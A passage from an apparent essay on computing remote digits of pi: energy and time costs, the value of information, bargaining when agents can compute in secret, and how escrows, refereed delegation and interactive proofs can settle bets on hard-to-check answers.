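| Position of the digit | Operations | Energy at the record run's efficiency | Energy at Landauer's minimum | Within Lloyd's limit? |
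|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8 × 10^9 | 4 joules | 2 × 10^−11 joules | Yes |
| 3.14 × 10^14 (the record) | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^10 joules (measured) | 0.1 joules | Yes |
| 10^43 | 3 × 10^49 | 10^40 joules | 8 × 10^28 joules | Yes |
| 10^(10^10) | about 10^(10^10) | about 10^(10^10) joules | about 10^(10^10) joules | No |

The entries in the last row look alike because the position is so large that multiplying or dividing it by 10^30 makes no visible difference. A home computer would have enough memory to calculate a hexadecimal digit at that position, but it could never finish. Writing down the position takes about 4 gigabytes, and the method needs room for only a few numbers of that size.

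The third row is a check on a claim in *Logical uncertainty, computation costs and bargaining over potential nothingness*, which says that computing the 10^43rd digit takes "at least around" 10^43 operations. The author admits in a footnote to not having estimated the number. The claim is right as a minimum for known methods, since they all add up a number of terms proportional to the digit's position, but the actual number of operations is probably a few million times higher.

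Nobody can compute the 10^43rd digit with current technology, although the laws of physics allow it. The calculation would take 3 × 10^49 operations, whereas Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10^31 by 2001. StorageReview's server would need about 10^29 years. At that server's efficiency, the calculation would use about a million years of the Sun's entire output, but at Landauer's minimum it would use less than four minutes of it. By Lloyd's speed limit, a kilogram of matter that put all its energy into computing could finish in about a twentieth of a second, but nobody has any idea how to build such a machine.

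If the digit is decimal, storage is a further obstacle. At five bytes per digit, computing all the digits up to it would fill about 8 × 10^29 of the drives that StorageReview used, which would weigh thousands of times as much as the Earth. Bellard's method avoids the storage but takes on the order of 10^86 steps. Even at Landauer's minimum, those steps would use more energy than converting our whole galaxy into energy would release. Two agents who want a digit that stays unknown would do better to choose a decimal one.

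### Could there be a much cheaper way?

All these figures are for known methods and don't rule out faster ones. Bailey and colleagues thought that computing one digit might well take about as many operations as computing all the digits before it, but that this was "probably very hard to prove". Nobody has proved it or anything close to it. *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers* (2011) reports "virtually no lower bounds" for the related problem of finding a distant bit of an algebraic number, such as the square root of 2. Allender and colleagues have some lower bounds, which they call quite weak, but these apply to algebraic numbers, and pi is not algebraic.

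Finding the nth digit of pi takes memory only in proportion to the length of n, meaning the number of digits needed to write n down. Computer scientists suspect that some problems that need so little memory still take a very long time to solve, but whether any do is a major open question, known as P versus PSPACE. A proof that no method can find digits of pi in a number of steps bounded by a power of the length of n would settle that question, so the lack of progress is unsurprising and we shouldn't expect a proof soon.

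If a method's running time grew with the cube of the number of bits in n, finding the 10^43rd digit would take about three million steps, a trivial amount of computation, because its position is 143 bits long. Even the 10^(10^10)th digit would come down to around 4 × 10^31 steps. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist. The surprise of the 1990s is a weaker reason for doubt than it is sometimes taken to be, because it reduced the memory needed to compute a digit but left the number of operations almost unchanged.

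For a single digit, minimum computing time is hard to define in a useful way. One very short program prints "odd", another prints "even", and one of them correctly gives the digit's parity in a single step. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, make this point about testing whether a particular number is prime. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which program is right, so its speed doesn't help them. Theorems about computing time avoid this problem because they concern a single program that works for every position.

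### The value of knowing the digit

Suppose somebody offers Ana a bet in which she wins S units if the digit is odd and loses S if it is even. If her credence that it is odd is one half, accepting has an expected value of ½S − ½S = 0, the same as refusing. If she computes the digit first, she accepts when it is odd and refuses when it is even, so she expects ½S + ½ × 0 = S/2. Computing is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than S/2.

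This is an ordinary calculation of the value of information. Halpern and Pass illustrate it with an investor who can buy a bond worth 1 or a stock that is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so the investor buys the bond. If she could learn the stock's value first, she would buy the stock when it is worth 3 and the bond otherwise, for an average of 7/3. The information is worth 4/3, the difference between that average and the 1 she gets from the bond.

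The same method covers credences other than one half. If Ana's credence in "odd" is p, knowing the digit is worth S times the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.9 that is S/10, because she would have accepted the bet anyway and computing helps only in the one case in ten where she would have lost. For the bet that paid $12 or cost $10 in the discussion of UDT1.5, computing raised the expected value from $1 to $6, so it was worth up to $5. Savage complained that an agent would have to compute a remote digit whatever the cost, but an agent that follows this rule computes it only when knowing the digit is worth more than the computation costs.

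Two agents can face very different costs for computing digits at similar positions. StorageReview puts the electricity for its record at $517, at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who already owned the server could have recouped that by computing the 314-trillionth digit for an even-money bet of more than $1,034. The previous record, of 300 trillion digits, ran on a cluster that used an estimated $4,032 of electricity, so the bet would have had to exceed $8,064.

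The cost also falls over time. Yee points out that a long enough computation would finish sooner if one waited for faster hardware before starting, and crudely estimates that this happens for computations of two to three years. At the record's pace, a computation that long would reach two or three quadrillion digits. If a bet stays open for decades, Ana should compare S/2 with the lowest cost she expects before the deadline, not today's cost.

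Under the rule, the 10^43rd hexadecimal digit would be worth computing, although the comment suggests that the two AI systems might prefer to spend so much computing power on something else. They are bargaining over parts of the universe, and a star like the Sun gives off about 10^44 joules in its lifetime. With one such star at stake, S/2 would be thousands of times the energy needed to find the digit, even at 2025 efficiency. The systems would need an enormous number of computers, each working on its own share of the terms, but they would have good reason to build them. The storage needed for a decimal digit might well deter them.

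All this assumes that the offer stays open while Ana computes the digit. If the other side expects her to do so, it may withdraw the offer or change the odds.

### Games in which computing has a price

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, extend this reasoning to game theory. In their opening example, a player is given a random odd number and asked whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computation, so the best choice is always to work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough, because a right answer earns only one dollar more.

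In Halpern and Pass's framework, each player chooses a program rather than an action. The program reads the player's private information and then acts. Each program has a complexity on each input, which might be its running time, memory use or some other measure. A player's payoff depends on what everyone's programs do and on how complex they are. In Ana's bet, the candidates would be a program that refuses, one that accepts, and one that computes the digit and accepts if it is odd. The third has the highest payoff if complexity is ignored, and she chooses it only if it still has the highest payoff when complexity is included. To describe uncertainty like hers, Halpern and Pass allow states of the world in which a mathematical falsehood is true, as Cowen and Hanson did for disagreements.

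If computation reduces players' payoffs, a game may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone. Ordinary games with finitely many players and moves always have at least one if players may randomise. Halpern and Pass give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which playing a fixed move reduces a player's payoff by 1 and choosing at random reduces it by 2. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice before these deductions, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one would do better by changing. An equilibrium exists if randomising carries no extra deduction, and even when it carries one, there are strategies from which no player could gain more than some fixed amount by switching.

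The computation a strategy requires can also explain cooperation. If Ana and Ben repeat a deal for exactly 100 digits, each might plan to stop paying on the last one. Knowing that, neither would have a reason to pay on the one before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Pass analyse the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. To gain by defecting at the end, a player has to keep count of the rounds, which takes memory. In their version, defecting in the last round gains 2 units. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, that gain after 100 rounds is worth only about 0.01 units at the start. If keeping count lowers a player's payoff by more than that, both players do best to cooperate throughout.

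The framework also puts a value on learning how to compute something. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1 million in a safe with a 40-bit combination, and a person who has time to try about a million combinations (2^20). The person has about a one in a million chance of opening the safe, so the attempt is worth roughly $1. Learning the first 20 bits of the combination doesn't change anyone's credence about the secret, but it is worth almost the full million because it makes the search feasible. Bailey and colleagues discovered information of this sort, which left every credence about a remote digit at one half but made some of those digits much easier to compute.

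Halpern and Pass assume that players know what each program costs to run, and they don't charge for the effort of choosing among programs. Assuming known costs is reasonable for a digit of pi, because anyone can estimate the running time from the digit's position. It is less reasonable for an unproved conjecture, where a search for a proof might take an hour or never end. Their framework can handle that by treating the cost as uncertain. If Ana thinks that a search costing c units has a probability q of settling the conjecture, and her credence in the conjecture is one half, then the search is worth making for an even-money bet only if c is less than qS/2. Estimating q also takes some thinking, which the model doesn't charge for.

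## How does the chance to compute in secret change the bargain?

If Ben names a price and gives Ana time to think, she can compute the digit and accept only when the price is bad for him. He knows this, so her ability to compute affects what he offers even if she never uses it. *Bargaining with endogenous information* (Dang, 2008) works out what this ability is worth and finds that it can also stop two agents from making a deal that both know would benefit them.

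### One offer for an asset

Suppose Ana owns an asset whose basic value is 200 if a certain digit is odd and 100 if it is even. The asset is worth 5 more than its basic value to Ben and 5 less to Ana, so a sale creates a gain of 10 whatever the digit is. Both think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. Ben makes a single offer, which Ana can accept or reject. Either of them can pay c to compute the digit, Ben before he makes the offer and Ana after she hears it. Each can see whether the other has computed the digit, but not the result. Both care only about their average gain.

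Before anyone computes the digit, the asset is worth an average of 155 to Ben and 145 to Ana. If computing were impossible, Ben would offer 145. Ana couldn't do better by refusing, so she would accept, and he would keep the whole gain of 10.

If Ana can compute the digit, she can respond to an offer of 145 by computing it and selling only if it is even. The asset is then worth 95 to her, so she gains 50 by selling. This happens half the time, so computing gains her 25 − c on average. This is the S/2 rule again, because selling at 145 amounts to an even-money bet of 50 units on the digit. If c is 25 or more, she has no reason to compute, and Ben still gets everything.

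At c = 22, Ana would gain 3 by computing and nothing by accepting 145 without computing, so Ben has to raise his offer until accepting is as good for her as computing. At 151, accepting gains her 6, and computing gains her ½ × (151 − 95) − 22 = 6. So Ben offers 151, Ana accepts without computing, and he keeps 4 of the 10 units. For any c between 20 and 25, her share is 50 − 2c, so each unit she cuts from her cost of computing gains her two. At c = 20, Ben has to offer the full 155, and Ana can get the whole gain. Ben is then indifferent between trading and not trading, so they may fail to trade.

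Now suppose that c is 15. If Ben offers 155, Ana gains 10 by accepting but ½ × 60 − 15 = 15 by computing. She will therefore compute and sell only if the digit is even, when the asset is worth just 105 to Ben. Economists call this adverse selection, where people accept only the offers that are bad for whoever made them. To stop her from computing, Ben would have to offer 165, which is more than the asset is worth to him on average. If he instead expected her to compute, he would have to offer at least 125 to cover her cost, which is still more than the 105 the asset would be worth to him when she sold. He therefore makes no offer that she would accept, and they don't trade, although neither has computed anything and both know that a sale would create 10 units.

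When c is low enough, Ben does better by computing the digit himself, but Ana can't tell whether his offer is honest. If he always offered 95 for an even digit and 195 for an odd one, she could accept every offer without checking, and he would then offer 95 every time. So in equilibrium he must sometimes bluff, and she must sometimes check. At c = 4, in the equilibrium that is best for Ben, he offers about 99 when the digit is even. When it is odd, he offers 195 about 96% of the time and otherwise bluffs with 99. Ana computes the digit after about nine in ten of the low offers. The sale fails when she catches him bluffing, which happens about one time in 50. They spend almost 6 of the 10 units on computing, which leaves Ben with an average gain of 3.9 and Ana with none.

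| Cost of computing | What happens | Ben's gain | Ana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | Sale at 145, nobody computes | 10 | 0 |
| 22 | Sale at 151, nobody computes | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | Sale at 155, nobody computes (or no sale) | 0 | 10 (or 0) |
| Between about 6.5 and 20 | No sale, nobody computes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ben computes, Ana often checks, the sale sometimes fails | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0 | Both know the digit, sale at 95 or 195 | 10 | 0 |

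The lower limit of the range without trade is the least certain number in the table. Above 10, computing would cost more than the whole gain from the sale, so Ben won't do it. Below 10, the limit depends on how much of the gain he loses to bluffing and checking. A formula in Dang (2006), *Alternating Offer Bargaining with Endogenous Information*, an earlier version of the article, gives a limit of about 5.2. Glode, Green and Lowery (2010), in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*, report several algebraic mistakes in the published article's treatment of an informed buyer, and their corrected formula gives about 6.5. Their results agree with Dang's on the two upper limits, 20 and 25.

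Letting Ana make a counter-offer may not help. In the earlier version, Dang shows that two agents in Ana and Ben's position at c = 15 never agree, however many offers they exchange, unless the cost of computing falls faster than the gain from trade.

### When nobody can see who has computed

Ana can't easily see what Ben's computer is doing, whereas a bank might notice that a trading partner has hired analysts. At c = 22, their agreement depends on her knowing that he hasn't computed the digit. If he can compute it secretly, he can choose to offer 151 only when the digit is odd and the asset is worth 205 to him. That gains him ½ × 54 − 22 = 5 on average, more than the 4 he gets by trading honestly. Ana would then be selling an asset worth 195 to her for 151, so she can't safely accept 151 without checking.

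Dang (2005), in *On bargaining with endogenous information*, studies hidden computing in an auction where buyer and seller both submit prices. When the cost of computing is in a middle range, the agents can trade in equilibrium only if at least one of them chooses its plan at random. When the cost is low, they always waste something on computing if they trade.

Hidden computing matters most when one side has much more computing power than the other. Suppose computing the digit costs Ana 30 and Ben 4. If she can see that he isn't using his computer, his advantage is harmless. He offers 145, she accepts, and he has no reason to compute because he already has the whole gain. If she can't see it, accepting 145 is risky, because he could gain ½ × 60 − 4 = 26 by computing first and buying only when the digit is odd. She might protect herself by insisting on 195, but then he would buy only when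 the digit is odd, and they would lose half of the sales. Dang finds the same kind of partial trade when costs are unequal. Ben would therefore gain if he could prove that his computer was idle.

More computing power can also hurt the agent who answers the offer. If Ben is too slow to compute, only Ana's cost of computing matters. She gains 8 if her cost is 21, but if it is 12, they don't trade. If it is 3, Ben offers 101 and lets her compute. She then sells only if the digit is even, which just covers her cost, and Ben gains 2. Ana does best when she is just slow enough that Ben finds it worthwhile to pay her not to compute.

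### Would proof of the digit solve the problem?

All these results assume that someone who has computed the digit can't prove the answer. Dang notes that if private information were easy to verify, the agents could solve the problem with a contract that covered every case. Ana and Ben could agree on a price of 200 if the digit is odd and 100 if it is even. Each would gain 5 either way, so neither would have a reason to compute the digit before signing or to fear that the other had.

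Anyone who computes a digit of pi correctly gets the same answer, but if Ben just announces that the digit is odd, Ana learns nothing unless she trusts him or pays c to repeat his work. A contract that depends on the digit is useful only if its enforcer can find out the digit. Whether the enforcer can do that without repeating the whole computation is a separate question.

Even a perfect proof of the digit wouldn't save a deal to share risk if one side may have computed the digit in secret before signing. Ana and Ben pooled their claims on the warehouse so that each would get 50 units instead of 100 or nothing. If Ana can secretly compute the digit first, she will sign only if it is even. She then gets 100 units half the time and 50 the rest of the time, instead of the certain 50 she would get by signing without knowing the digit. With square-root utility, she would pay almost 22 units for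 the computation. Ben would give up half of his property whenever the digit was even and receive nothing when it was odd, so if he suspects her, he should refuse. They can't fix this by making the terms depend on the digit, because the deal was meant to give each of them the same amount either way. Dang's asset is different because selling it creates 10 units whatever the digit is.

### What private knowledge is worth

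An agent might spend a great deal to be the only one who knows a fact. Hirshleifer calculated how much in his corn example, where a claim to one unit next year costs 0.3 units of present corn if it pays out in the good state and 0.5 if it pays out in the bad state. Suppose one person learns in secret that the good state is coming. He knows his claim to 80 units in the bad state is worthless, but he can still sell it for 40 units of present corn and buy claims to another 133 units in the good state.

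He can do better still by speculating. He trades everything he owns, worth 200 units of present corn, for claims on the good state, and then tells everyone what he knows. The price of those claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333 units. He sells some of the claims and eats more corn both this year and next.

In Hirshleifer's example, utility is the natural logarithm of this year's corn plus the natural logarithm of next year's. The last column of the table gives the increase in corn that would raise expected utility by as much, if the increase were the same in both years and in either state.

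| Who learns the state in advance | Expected utility | Equivalent increase in corn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5370 | None |
| One person, who adjusts only his own consumption | 10.2100 | 40% |
| One person, who speculates and then publishes | 10.8830 | 96% |
| Everybody | 9.5370 | None |

So knowing the answer first is worth almost as much to one person as doubling all the corn he will ever eat, although it is worth nothing to the community. The amount of corn is fixed, so he gains only what others lose. Hirshleifer compares spending resources on such knowledge to mining gold to use as money, since a larger money supply serves people no better than a smaller one. If the fact were a remote digit of pi, traders would buy faster computers to compute it first, and the community would lose whatever the computers cost.

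The same opportunity exists when a discovery is useful. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years mostly failing to stop others from copying it. He knew about the machine first, so he could have speculated in land suited to cotton. A mathematician who found a fast way to factor large numbers could bet against the company selling encryption before publishing the method.

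Hirshleifer's figures are too high for a bargain between two agents. His speculator trades in a market so large that his orders don't change the price and nobody asks why he is selling. If Ana suddenly offers to sell all her claims on an even digit, Ben will probably guess that she has computed the digit and found it to be odd.

### A race in computing power

Glode and colleagues describe a race that can arise when two agents bargain directly. Traders in their model can spend money in advance, for instance on hiring experts, to make valuing an asset cheaper later. They know how much the others have invested but not whether they themselves will make or answer an offer. Valuing the asset is useful only in bargaining.

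Ana and Ben each start with a cost of 25 and an even chance of making the offer. Whoever makes it gains 10 and the other gains nothing, so each expects to gain 5. If Ana reduces her cost to 22, she gains 6 when she answers an offer and still gains 10 when she makes one, for an average of 8. Ben's average falls to 2. If Ben then does the same, both average 5 again, minus what they spent to reduce their costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by investing but both would be better off if neither did.

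If further improvements remain cheap enough, both continue until computing the digit costs each of them 20. If Ana went slightly below 20, Ben would no longer make her an offer worth accepting, and she would lose the 10 units she gains whenever she answers one. If she went far below 20, she could profit by computing the digit before making her own offers, but by less than the 10 units she would lose. At a cost of 20 they still trade without computing anything, but a small change can now prevent the trade. If the difference between the asset's two values rises from 100 to 110, the range of costs at which they don't trade extends up to 22.5, and they lose the whole gain from trading. Glode and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why banks stopped trading with each other in 2007 and 2008. The banks had hired many experts to value complicated securities, and when those values became more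 uncertain, every bank had reason to fear that its trading partner knew more.

Computing power usually has other uses, so agents wouldn't buy it only to gain an advantage in bargaining. But agents that buy it for those other uses may unintentionally become able to compute a digit, which could make a previously safe deal unsafe.

### Searching for a favourable digit

If Ana proposes the deal, she can choose which digit of pi it depends on. If she wins on an odd digit, she can compute a few digits first and propose a position where the digit is odd. Asking her to justify her choice gives little protection. If she can think of ten positions that would look innocent, such as her birthday or her house number, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one has an odd digit.

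Suppose Ben thinks there is a probability s that she has searched. His credence that the digit is odd should then be s + ½(1 − s), or (1 + s)/2. At s = 0.2 this is 0.6, so he can expect to lose 2 units on an even-money bet of 10. If the only purpose of a bet is to win, any suspicion is reason enough to refuse. A lottery for the painting can survive more suspicion, because neither of them can have the painting without the other's agreement. At s = 0.2, Ben still has a 40% chance of winning something worth 100 to him, whereas without a deal he gets nothing. He might well accept, though he would have good reason to ask for a fairer way of choosing the digit.

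### What can the agents do about it?

The agents can agree on the stakes first and then draw the position by a physical lottery. Six rolls of a ten-sided die pick one of the first million positions, and any computer can find the digit in less than a second. Both agents have signed before they know the position, so neither could have searched for the digit in advance. But two agents who trust the die could let it decide the winner directly. Using pi helps only if the digits are hard to compute, because then someone who can load the die but doesn't know which positions have odd digits gains nothing by loading it.

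If they have no die that both trust, they can choose a digit that neither can afford to compute. In Dang's model, the computation only has to cost at least a quarter of the difference between the asset's two values. If these differ by $1,000, $250 is enough, about half the cost of the electricity for StorageReview's record run. The digit must lie beyond the 314 trillion that anyone can download, and it must be too expensive even for the agent with the better computers. Ben also has to trust that Ana doesn't know a faster method, and nobody can prove that no such method exists. The digit only has to be too expensive until both have signed, so they could pick one that they expect to be affordable in ten years and settle then. Someone does have to compute it eventually, or neither agent can collect.

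Drawing another position or choosing a more distant one works only if any digit will do. The two companies that want to insure each other against a fast way to factor large numbers can't choose a different question, because the value of what they are trading depends on this one.

In that case, Ben can set a short deadline. Ana's power in Dang's model comes from being able to compute after she hears the offer. If the computation takes months and the offer lapses in a week, she can't finish in time. Dang finds that if both agents can compute only before bargaining begins, and each can see whether the other has done so, neither computes and they always trade. Ben then takes the whole gain from the trade, so Ana may not welcome a deadline. A deadline also doesn't protect her if Ben secretly computed the digit before he made the offer.

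They could instead commit to not computing. At c = 15 this would save a sale worth 10 units. If only Ana promised, though, Ben would offer 145 and keep the whole gain, so she should promise only as part of an agreement that also fixes the price. At a price of 150, each would gain 5. The promises are credible only if each can check that the other is keeping them. A months-long run like StorageReview's would be hard to hide from an inspector, but nobody could detect a computation that takes a fraction of a second. I think these promises are therefore most useful for facts that take a lot of computation but are still feasible to compute, and close to worthless for the millionth digit of pi.

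A rule that forces people to share what they learn would also reduce the incentive to compute. Dang describes a 1994 model by the legal economist Steven Shavell in which traders can prove what they have learned. When learning is cheap, they spend money on information that is useless to society unless they have to disclose it. According to *The Taxation of Bilateral Trade with Endogenous Information* (Dang and Morath, 2015), a tax on profits can also help, because it takes away part of what a trader gains by computing. A tax on each transaction has the opposite effect, because it makes a bad purchase more expensive and so gives the buyer more reason to check first.

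If the agents will learn the digit for free after they sign, they can write a contract that makes computing it early pointless. The economists Jacques Crémer and Fahad Khalil analysed such contracts in 1992. As Dang describes their model, someone hires a producer to make a good, and the producer can pay to learn the cost of production before signing or learn it for free once production starts. The producer never pays to learn it early, even when it is cheap to do so.

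Suppose Ana wants Ben to do a job that is worth 25 to her and will cost him 10 if a digit is even and 30 if it is odd. If she offers a fixed fee of 20 and doesn't let him withdraw, he breaks even on average by signing at once. But if he computes the digit first and signs only if it is even, he gains 5 on average, minus the cost c of computing it. Ben will learn the digit anyway as soon as he starts work, so Ana can instead let him withdraw without penalty at that point. Computing early then gains him nothing, because he can already avoid the job if the digit is odd. Neither of them loses if he withdraws, because the job would cost him more than it is worth to her.

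## How can a bet be settled when the answer is hard to check?

In Ana's job contract, Ben learns the digit for free as soon as he starts work. With most remote digits, someone has to spend resources on the computation before anyone learns the answer. *Logical uncertainty, computation costs and bargaining over potential nothingness* proposes an escrow for such cases, with the stake locked up until an agreed condition decides who receives it. DeepCent's system again asks Agent-4 for territory in return for a share of a parallel universe, which now exists only if the 10^43rd digit of pi is even. Agent-4 replies that neither of them may use the territory until someone computes the digit. If the digit is odd, the offer was worthless and Agent-4 takes the territory. If it is even, DeepCent's system takes the territory and Agent-4 gets the promised share of the parallel universe. The territory stays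 locked until one of them is willing to spend the resources to compute the digit.

### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Suppose Ana and Ben lock up property worth 100 units, which goes to Ana if a certain digit of pi is odd and to Ben if it is even. Computing the digit is quick and costs 5 units. The property loses 1% of its value each year it stays locked because nobody can use it. If Ana computes and publishes the digit today, she expects 50 − 5 = 45 units and Ben expects 50. If Ben does so a year from now, she expects 49.5. She would rather wait up to ten years for Ben to pay for the computation than pay for it today, and Ben would likewise rather wait for her.

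If both follow the same strategy in this waiting game, each starts the computation with a probability of about 10% a year. Ana loses about 0.5 units by waiting a year, but she also gets a 10% chance that Ben will start the computation and save her 5 units. That chance is worth 0.5 units, so she is indifferent between starting and waiting. On average, the property stays locked for about five years. Each expects only 45 units, the same as if both had paid for the computation on the first day.

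Ana also has no reason to publish a digit that makes her lose. If she computes it in secret and finds it is even, she can keep quiet, and the property stays locked until Ben pays for the same computation. They can avoid both problems by agreeing to use the locked property to reimburse whoever first supplies the answer, even the loser or a stranger, for the cost of computing it.

This payment doesn't help if the computation is slow. If it takes ten years, the 100 units shrink to 90.4, paying for the computation leaves 85.4, and each side expects about 42.7, compared with 50 from an immediate split. When both sides think "odd" has a probability of one half and value every unit equally, an escrow can't leave them better off than an immediate split, and agents who dislike risk lose more by waiting.

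An escrow can still be worthwhile for an agent who wants to pay only if the digit means it will get something in return. When DeepCent's system wanted 50 units in return for a possible 150, Agent-4 would gain an average of 25 by paying at once. With an escrow, Agent-4 gets its territory back if the digit is odd. Its average gain rises to about 38, even if everything loses 1% a year for ten years and the computation costs 5 units. DeepCent's system would rather have the 50 units at once, so Agent-4 may have to insist on the escrow.

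Ana and Ben might also choose an escrow if they disagree about the digit. With 85.4 units left after ten years, each prefers waiting to an even split if they think their chance of winning is above 58.5%. If both put their own chance at 60%, each expects 51.3 units, slightly more than the 50 from an even split. This gain depends on a difference of opinion that is hard to justify for a digit of pi.

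Delay costs much less when the deposited assets keep earning a return. The two companies insuring each other against a fast way to factor large numbers could deposit government bonds and leave the interest in the account. They can't split the deposit immediately instead, because the payment is meant to help whichever company the answer harms.

### Finding the one disputed step

Whoever controls the escrow has to know the digit before releasing the property, but may not have to compute it, because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. Dang assumed that an agent who has computed the answer can't prove it, in which case the controller would have to repeat the computation. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) designed a method called refereed delegation for a weak computer to judge between the claims of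 powerful ones.

The method treats a computation as a long series of small steps. After each step, the machine has a state, which includes everything in its memory. A hash function turns each state into a short fingerprint. Two different states could have the same fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains how a referee can use these fingerprints to settle a dispute.

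Ana and Ben first agree on the program and its starting state. Each runs it and sends the referee a fingerprint of the final state. If the fingerprints match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee asks both for the fingerprint at the halfway point. If those match, the disagreement arose in the second half; otherwise, it arose in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step is left.

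In a 16-step computation, for example, the referee might find that the fingerprints match after step 8, differ after step 12, differ after step 10 and match after step 9. After these four questions, the referee knows that the dispute is over step 10. The referee then asks Ana for the few pieces of memory that step 10 reads or changes, carries out the step and compares the resulting fingerprint with hers. Ana wins if they match, and Ben wins if they don't.

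The referee can do this without the whole memory. To build the fingerprint, the machine hashes each piece of memory, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains. To show that a piece of memory belongs to the agreed state, Ana supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recalculates the fingerprint. For a memory as large as the record pi computation used, this takes about 48 hashes.

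The number of halving rounds grows very slowly with the length of the computation. A dispute over 10^15 steps takes about 50 rounds, and one over 10^43 steps takes 143. Finding the 10^43rd digit of pi would probably take about 3 × 10^49 steps, but that is still only 165 rounds. If both sides answered within an hour each round, the referee would finish in a week.

The disputing agents do much more work than the referee. Each must run the whole computation once to make a claim. If they kept no intermediate states, they may have to recompute half of it to answer the referee's first question, a quarter for the second, and so on, or about one more full run in total. If they agree from the start, they skip the extra run and the referee does almost nothing. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on commercial cloud servers, and found it efficient enough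 to be practical.

A referee can also be a program. Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers), can run programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Each computer repeats the programs' calculations, so long ones are impractical, but checking a single disputed step is feasible. Several systems built on Ethereum settle disputes this way.

Systems that use fraud proofs have to give people time to respond. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), existing systems plan for an attacker who blocks an honest party's messages, and their designers assume the community will intervene within seven days. For a remote digit of pi, computing time may matter more. StorageReview's record computation of pi took 110 days, so a seven-day limit would favour whoever had finished the computation before making the claim.

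### What if neither side is honest?

Refereed delegation finds the right answer as long as at least one side is honest and can do the computation. If Ana and Ben both submit the same false answer, the referee sees no disagreement and accepts it.

Honesty is easier to expect in a bet, because the true answer always favours one of the two bettors, but that bettor must be able to compute it. Suppose Ben bets that the digit is even and he is right, but only Ana has computed it. She can claim it is odd. Ben may suspect she is lying, but he has no fingerprint of his own to compare with hers at the halfway point.

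Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires the models to have equal abilities and one of them to be truthful, which may not be realistic. They develop methods that use only one model, for computations that rely on human judgement or an outside database. Computing a digit of pi requires neither, so older methods apply to it.

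Even a bettor who can compute the answer may decide not to check. Suppose checking Ana's claim costs Ben 5 units and the stake is 100. He should check only if he thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is lying. If she always tells the truth, he saves money by not checking, but if he never checks, she can safely lie. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) calls this the verifier's dilemma. In its example, people who run blockchain computers save time by skipping checks that everyone else relies on.

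A deposit makes lying less attractive. Nehab and Teixeira describe a proposal in which both sides put down money before a dispute. The winner gets their deposit back and half of the loser's, and the system destroys the other half. Without that last rule, someone could stage a dispute between two accounts they own and delay a settlement at no cost. However, the deposit has to grow with the amount at stake, so only the rich can make large bets.

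*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) describes how TrueBit, a system for running long computations outside Ethereum, rewards checking by planting false results at random and paying whoever detects them. If one result in 50 is a planted error and finding it pays 300 units, checking a result earns 6 units on average, which is enough to cover a checking cost of 5 units.

Ana and Ben may prefer to hire two other agents to compute the digit. Unlike bettors on opposite sides, those agents could avoid the work by agreeing on an invented answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes paying a large reward to an agent who breaks such an agreement and tells the truth. This puts the two agents in a prisoner's dilemma, but the outcome they would both like to avoid is the one their employers want.

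If anyone can join a dispute, one person could use hundreds of false identities, and an honest participant would have to defeat them one after another. Grouping participants into teams that claim the same answer doesn't solve this in the original method, because a dishonest participant could join the honest team and lose on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira therefore make everyone commit at the start to the computation's whole history of states, summarised in a single hash. Teammates can't change that history during the dispute, so the teams can compete in a knockout tournament. In their test, which used a computation of about 10 billion steps, one honest participant beat 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes. Recording the extra hashes raised the computation's running time from 109 to 250 seconds.

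### Proof from a single agent

*Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that refereed methods are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on one untrusted prover. An example in Rothblum's *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (2026) shows why a second agent helps. Suppose only Ana has run the computation. She tells Ben the final state and the state halfway through, and he picks one half at random to examine. They repeat this until one step is left, which he checks himself. If Ana lied about a single step, Ben catches her only if he picks the half containing the lie every time, which has a 1 in T chance for a computation of T steps. In refereed delegation, the honest opponent knows which half contains the lie and can point Ben to it.

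Interactive proofs, in which a prover answers a verifier's random questions, avoid this problem by making one false step affect nearly every answer. Ana encodes the computation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false one gives the wrong value almost everywhere. If d is a million and Ben chooses a point at random from 10^18 possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one in 10^12 chance of passing the test.

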